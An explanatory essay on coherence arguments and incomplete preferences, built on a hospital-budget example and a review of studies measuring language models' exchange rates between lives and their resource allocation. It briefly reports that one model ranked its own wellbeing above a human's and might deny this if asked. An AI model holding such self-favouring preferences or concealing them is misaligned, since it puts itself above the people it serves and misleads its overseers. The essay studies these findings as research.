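Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade an option because it was worse than one the hospital had turned down, and the hospital then had to take an option it liked even less. Every option left would be worse than the one it had turned down. A hospital that looked ahead would never have put itself in that position.

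### Replies to the memory rule

The rule constrains the hospital more if it can make partial changes. When it moved to Plan 2, it gave up ten old people to save three more children. It could have made two thirds of that change, giving up 6⅔ old people for two children. If it now gives up one child, its net gain is two children, so it must save at least 3⅓ old people in return or do worse than with the partial change. From then on, the rule requires it to act as if a child counts for at least 3⅓ old people. Later choices can narrow the range further.

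This explains how Thornley can be right without contradicting the theorem about weights. After a series of divisible choices that wasted nothing, some set of weights will fit the total. But the board didn't have those weights when it started, and it could have ended up with others if the offers had come in a different order.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued that rational preferences must be complete, and discussed a sequence like the hospital's. Thornley replies that nothing compels the hospital to make the second switch. A critic may still object, as critics of resolute choice do, that the hospital should ignore options it can no longer have. But unlike a resolute person, the hospital doesn't have to act against its present preference.

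John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who defends coherence arguments, instead holds that these arguments are about revealed preferences. An agent may also have preferences in some other sense, and those may have gaps, but it still has to choose, and we can ask whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Gaps can also cause losses when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the board makes a change only if it is an improvement under every weight in its range. The first offer would save three more children but seven fewer old people, and the second would save four more old people but one fewer child.

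| Change | Gain if a child counts for two old people | Gain if a child counts for five |
|---|---|---|
| Three more children, seven fewer old people | −1 | +8 |
| One fewer child, four more old people | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +7 |

The board refuses each change, although making both would have been better under every weight it accepts. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the board hasn't chosen anything worse than any option it turned down. If it had known that both changes would be offered, it could have planned to accept them together. But a board that had picked any weight between 2⅓ and 4 would have accepted both without knowing what was coming. That is a practical reason to pick a number, even for someone who doubts that any number is exactly right.

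### What the utility function is about

Whereas Thornley argues that an agent can avoid waste without having a utility function, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so having one tells us very little. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. If we score whatever it does in each situation as 1 and everything else as 0, the creature maximises its utility perfectly. Similarly, an administrator who valued carrying out exactly his own plan above any number of lives would count as consistent whatever the plan was.

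Wentworth answers that coherence arguments need two things that this example lacks. The first is a resource that serves as a measuring stick. Separate amounts of it must add up, and the agent must prefer having more, other things being equal, if only to exchange it for something else. The second is a stated set of things that the utility function is about. A man who spends $3 changing his pizza topping and ends up with the one he started with may have a utility function over whole histories of topping changes. But if he would rather have kept the $3, he can't have one over toppings alone.

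Robert's case meets both conditions, since his resource is money and his utility function depends on the number of patients saved in each group. Shah accepts that coherence arguments can tell us something once we add assumptions like these. He objected to people who left them out and tried to infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it is dangerous.

In 2024 Wentworth published a small theorem to show that the claim is not trivial once we specify what the utility function assigns value to. An agent moves through a series of states, and its choices fully determine where it goes. Only the final state has value. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state at every time, including states it never reaches. The theorem is that a policy whose conflicting choices connect all the final states is optimal only if every final state is equally good, and this is true of no other policy.

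To prove this, we work backwards from the end. The value of being in state S at time t is

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S.

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value. If the agent picks state A when it could have picked B, A must be worth at least as much as B. If it also picks B over A when it arrives from another state, B must be worth at least as much as A, so the two are equal. The final states they lead to must then be equally good. If chains of such equalities connect every final state, no state can be better than any other. Otherwise, we can sort the final states into groups, put the groups in an order that fits the agent's choices, and give higher groups higher values.

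For example, suppose three hospitals share the board's values and each follows a different one of its three plans. The hospitals with Plans 1 and 2 can switch to any of the plans, but the hospital with Plan 3 can switch only to Plan 2. All three keep their plans because none can find a change that is better under every weight in the range. Under any values that make this policy optimal, Plans 1 and 2 must be equally good, because each hospital declined the other's plan, and Plans 2 and 3 must be equally good for the same reason. All three plans are therefore equally good under those values, even though Plan 1 saves two more old people than Plan 3 and the same number of children.

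No hospital has wasted anything by itself, since the one with Plan 3 could never have had Plan 1. But if a health authority ran all three, it could move the second hospital to Plan 1 and the third to Plan 2. Together they would still save 33 children, and they would save 110 old people instead of 108. So Thornley is right that each hospital can have gaps in its preferences without making a dominated choice, but the authority still loses two lives if it lets all three act on those gaps.

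The theorem leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth notes that the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. The theorem also assumes that the agent values only the final state. If we could add rewards along the way, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. Wentworth concludes that coherence arguments apply mainly to agents that act now to affect something much later.

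In an earlier review of Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth also doubted that the known theorems are good enough. They assume that an agent has no relevant internal state, such as a memory that affects its choices, and Thornley's rule depends on such a state. Wentworth's main counterexample is a financial market. An idealised market wastes no resources, but in general it doesn't behave like a single agent with a utility function. Prices depend on how much money each trader has, and trading changes that. If the traders who like oranges grow rich, the market will value oranges more highly, although nobody's tastes have changed. Wentworth expects that a better theorem would show that an efficient system is equivalent to a market of agents with utility functions. A hospital board whose members bargain with one another may resemble that market more than it resembles Robert.

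He is also unsure how to identify a resource without assuming one. We know that money and energy are useful for many purposes, but in a simulated world with strange physics, we would have no general way to tell what counts as a resource.

### Pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour but thinks it can make some behaviour more likely. She argues that consistency depends on an agent's preferences as well as on what it does. For example, two couples sitting in parked cars may look the same from outside, although one is happy to stay there and the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

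Her example of an inconsistent machine is a program that shops for its owner. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, pays $2 more to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner pays $6 a week for a membership with classes he can't attend. We could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program really prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently each time, its own preferences give it a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

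Grace also expects these changes to make agents better at pursuing ordinary goals. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. A hospital that applies different weights in different departments would probably settle on something in between, and it would be strange for it to decide that its inconsistent weights were what it had wanted all along. An agent that no longer works against itself will usually have more effect on the world, which makes it more dangerous if its goals are bad.

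It is unclear how strong this pressure is. People still make the choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Grace also notes that an inconsistent agent may have no reason to reform by its own standards. Suppose Robert treats a child as exactly equal to two old people, and also as exactly equal to five. This commits him to treating two old people as equal to five, which implies that nothing is lost if three of the five die. He has a reason to reform only if his wish to save more people has more authority than his exchange rates. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, but need not become so.

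### Exchange rates in language models

With language models, researchers can look for consistent values directly, since they can ask a model the same question many times and clear its memory in between. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and required them to choose one of each pair. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for varying answers. The fitted probability that a model chooses x over y is

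Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x.

They also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They asked about saving different numbers of people in each country, fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people, and compared the curves. GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it might deny such preferences if asked directly.

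These figures don't determine how a model would divide a budget, although they resemble the weights in the hospital-budget argument. Each outcome is about one country, so the model never ranks a plan that saves people in both countries. Suppose a budget can save 11 people, at the same cost in either country. If a model scores a plan that saves j Japanese and u Americans as j + u/10, it will save 11 Japanese. If it instead uses (√j + √(u/10))², it will save ten Japanese and one American. Both formulas give an exchange rate of ten Americans to one Japanese when each plan saves people in only one country, so we can't tell which formula a model uses from its answers about such plans.

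Forced choices also make it hard to detect gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if it has no preference. To find a gap, a researcher could slightly improve one of two evenly matched outcomes and see whether the model starts to choose it reliably.

The exchange rates also change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes. The models answered the question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between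 money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It didn't do so for any region when asked the question on its own.

If a hospital used the same model in two departments with different instructions, it could therefore end up with two sets of weights. That would waste lives only if the departments could save more lives in both groups by rearranging what they do. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test for this, since none of the choices in their study drew on a shared budget. Ratios of utilities are also unstable when one utility is close to zero, so the median shift is more informative than the largest shifts, some of which exceed a hundredfold.

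A model's rankings may also have no effect on how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings that predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-back choices. They then gave seven models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund some outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, judges preferred that version about 77 per cent of the time, so the models could evidently write better.

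This weakens the case that the rankings are goals in the sense that worries safety researchers. It matters less for a hospital that asks a model to choose between plans, because the model's choices determine who gets treatment. Inconsistent choices could save fewer lives than the budget allows, even if the rankings aren't goals in that sense.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests for something closer to a price per life. Some systems use a model to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers that a computer can optimise. The study checks whether the averages of those numbers fit one stable function that gives everything a value in dollars. If they don't, no single set of dollar values can account for them. But passing the test wouldn't show that the values were the person's own.

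### Scarce treatments

Recent medical studies test several things that people call consistency. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presented 12 models and 25 doctors with 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two reasonable recommendations that favoured different values. The four values studied were autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers estimated a weight for each value by assuming that the log-odds of choosing a recommendation are a weighted sum of how much better it serves each value than the alternative does. For 10 of the models, they rejected the hypothesis that the four weights were equal.

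The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82 per cent of the dilemmas. Repeating answers doesn't rule out waste, because an administrator who bought Johnny's transplant and refused the dialysis machine every year would be just as predictable and would still waste lives. Fitting weights to a model's answers doesn't rule out waste either, because a statistical fit gives the closest weights even when no weights fit every decision.

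Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate stable answers from answers that fit together. They asked three models to compare pairs of people who needed emergency care or housing. Within each run, they counted circular triples and calculated

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ the most there could be),

which equals 1 if the comparisons form a perfect ranking. They also measured how far the final rankings agreed between runs. A model that picked a new random order each time would have no circular triples but would give different patients priority in each run. In their data, Llama had the fewest circular triples, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable. Even a model that did perfectly on both measures might spend badly, because a ranking by need doesn't tell us how many moderately ill patients it would give up to save one who is severely ill.

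Other studies are about fairness. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave models a choice between two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models put justice ahead of the other three medical values and tended to interpret it as equal distribution.

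Neither result shows that the models waste lives. One kidney saves one patient whichever patient the model chooses, and a model's answers can place blame on a patient without implying that blame should affect treatment. Equal distribution can be efficient in a single decision but waste lives over several, as Robert's rule of saving equal numbers each year shows. To test whether the models do this, researchers would have to vary the costs and benefits and add up the results.

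### Models with budgets

Economists' tests at least vary the options systematically. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models five moral questions under a series of linear constraints, which work like budgets with different prices. Each time, the model picked from 100 combinations of answers that met the constraint. The researchers then checked the choices against GARP, the axiom that Afriat proved equivalent to having a utility function that explains every choice.

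*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a measure of how badly choices fail that test. Afriat's efficiency index is, roughly, the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget without finding a conflict among the choices. The shopper who twice spent $5 when the other week's fruit would have cost $4 has an index of 0.8, which matches the fifth of her money that she wasted. But the index can equal one even when choices violate the axiom, and Robert's equal-numbers rule would also score one, although it wastes lives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that results on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also questions whether a prompt is like a budget.

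Two studies from 2026 gave models actual budgets and found clear waste. In one of them, *TRIAGE*, 20 models chose which problems to attempt and divided a fixed budget between them. Most of the chosen problems got less than they needed, typically by a factor of four. *TRIAGE* kept the problems, their order and the total budget the same, and changed only how much each problem received.

| How the budget is divided | Efficiency |
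|---|---|
| As the model chose | −0.57 |
| Equally between the selected problems | −0.13 |
| By measured cost, plus a 20 per cent margin | +0.12 |

Dividing the money according to measured cost improved the results of all 20 models. This is very close to Yudkowsky's test, since the same resources could have achieved more. Even an equal split, which requires no information about the problems, did better than the models' own plans.

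*ZEBRA* (2026) studies a model that divides money between the stages of a larger task. The model gave too much to planning and implementation, which used only 40 and 55 per cent of their shares, and too little to a stage that could have used more. Each stage has diminishing returns, so the best division makes the last dollar equally useful in every stage that gets money, just as Robert's price per life has to be the same in every ward.

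In both studies the models had one goal and misjudged what things would cost. Better estimates would fix that without changing their values. A test for conflicting values would need at least two goods, such as the children and old people in Robert's example, and separate decisions by the model. Researchers could have a model run the two hospital departments with opposite costs in separate conversations, and tell it that only the hospital-wide totals matter. If it saved equal numbers from both age groups in each conversation, it would waste lives as the two department heads did, even if its answers were stable.
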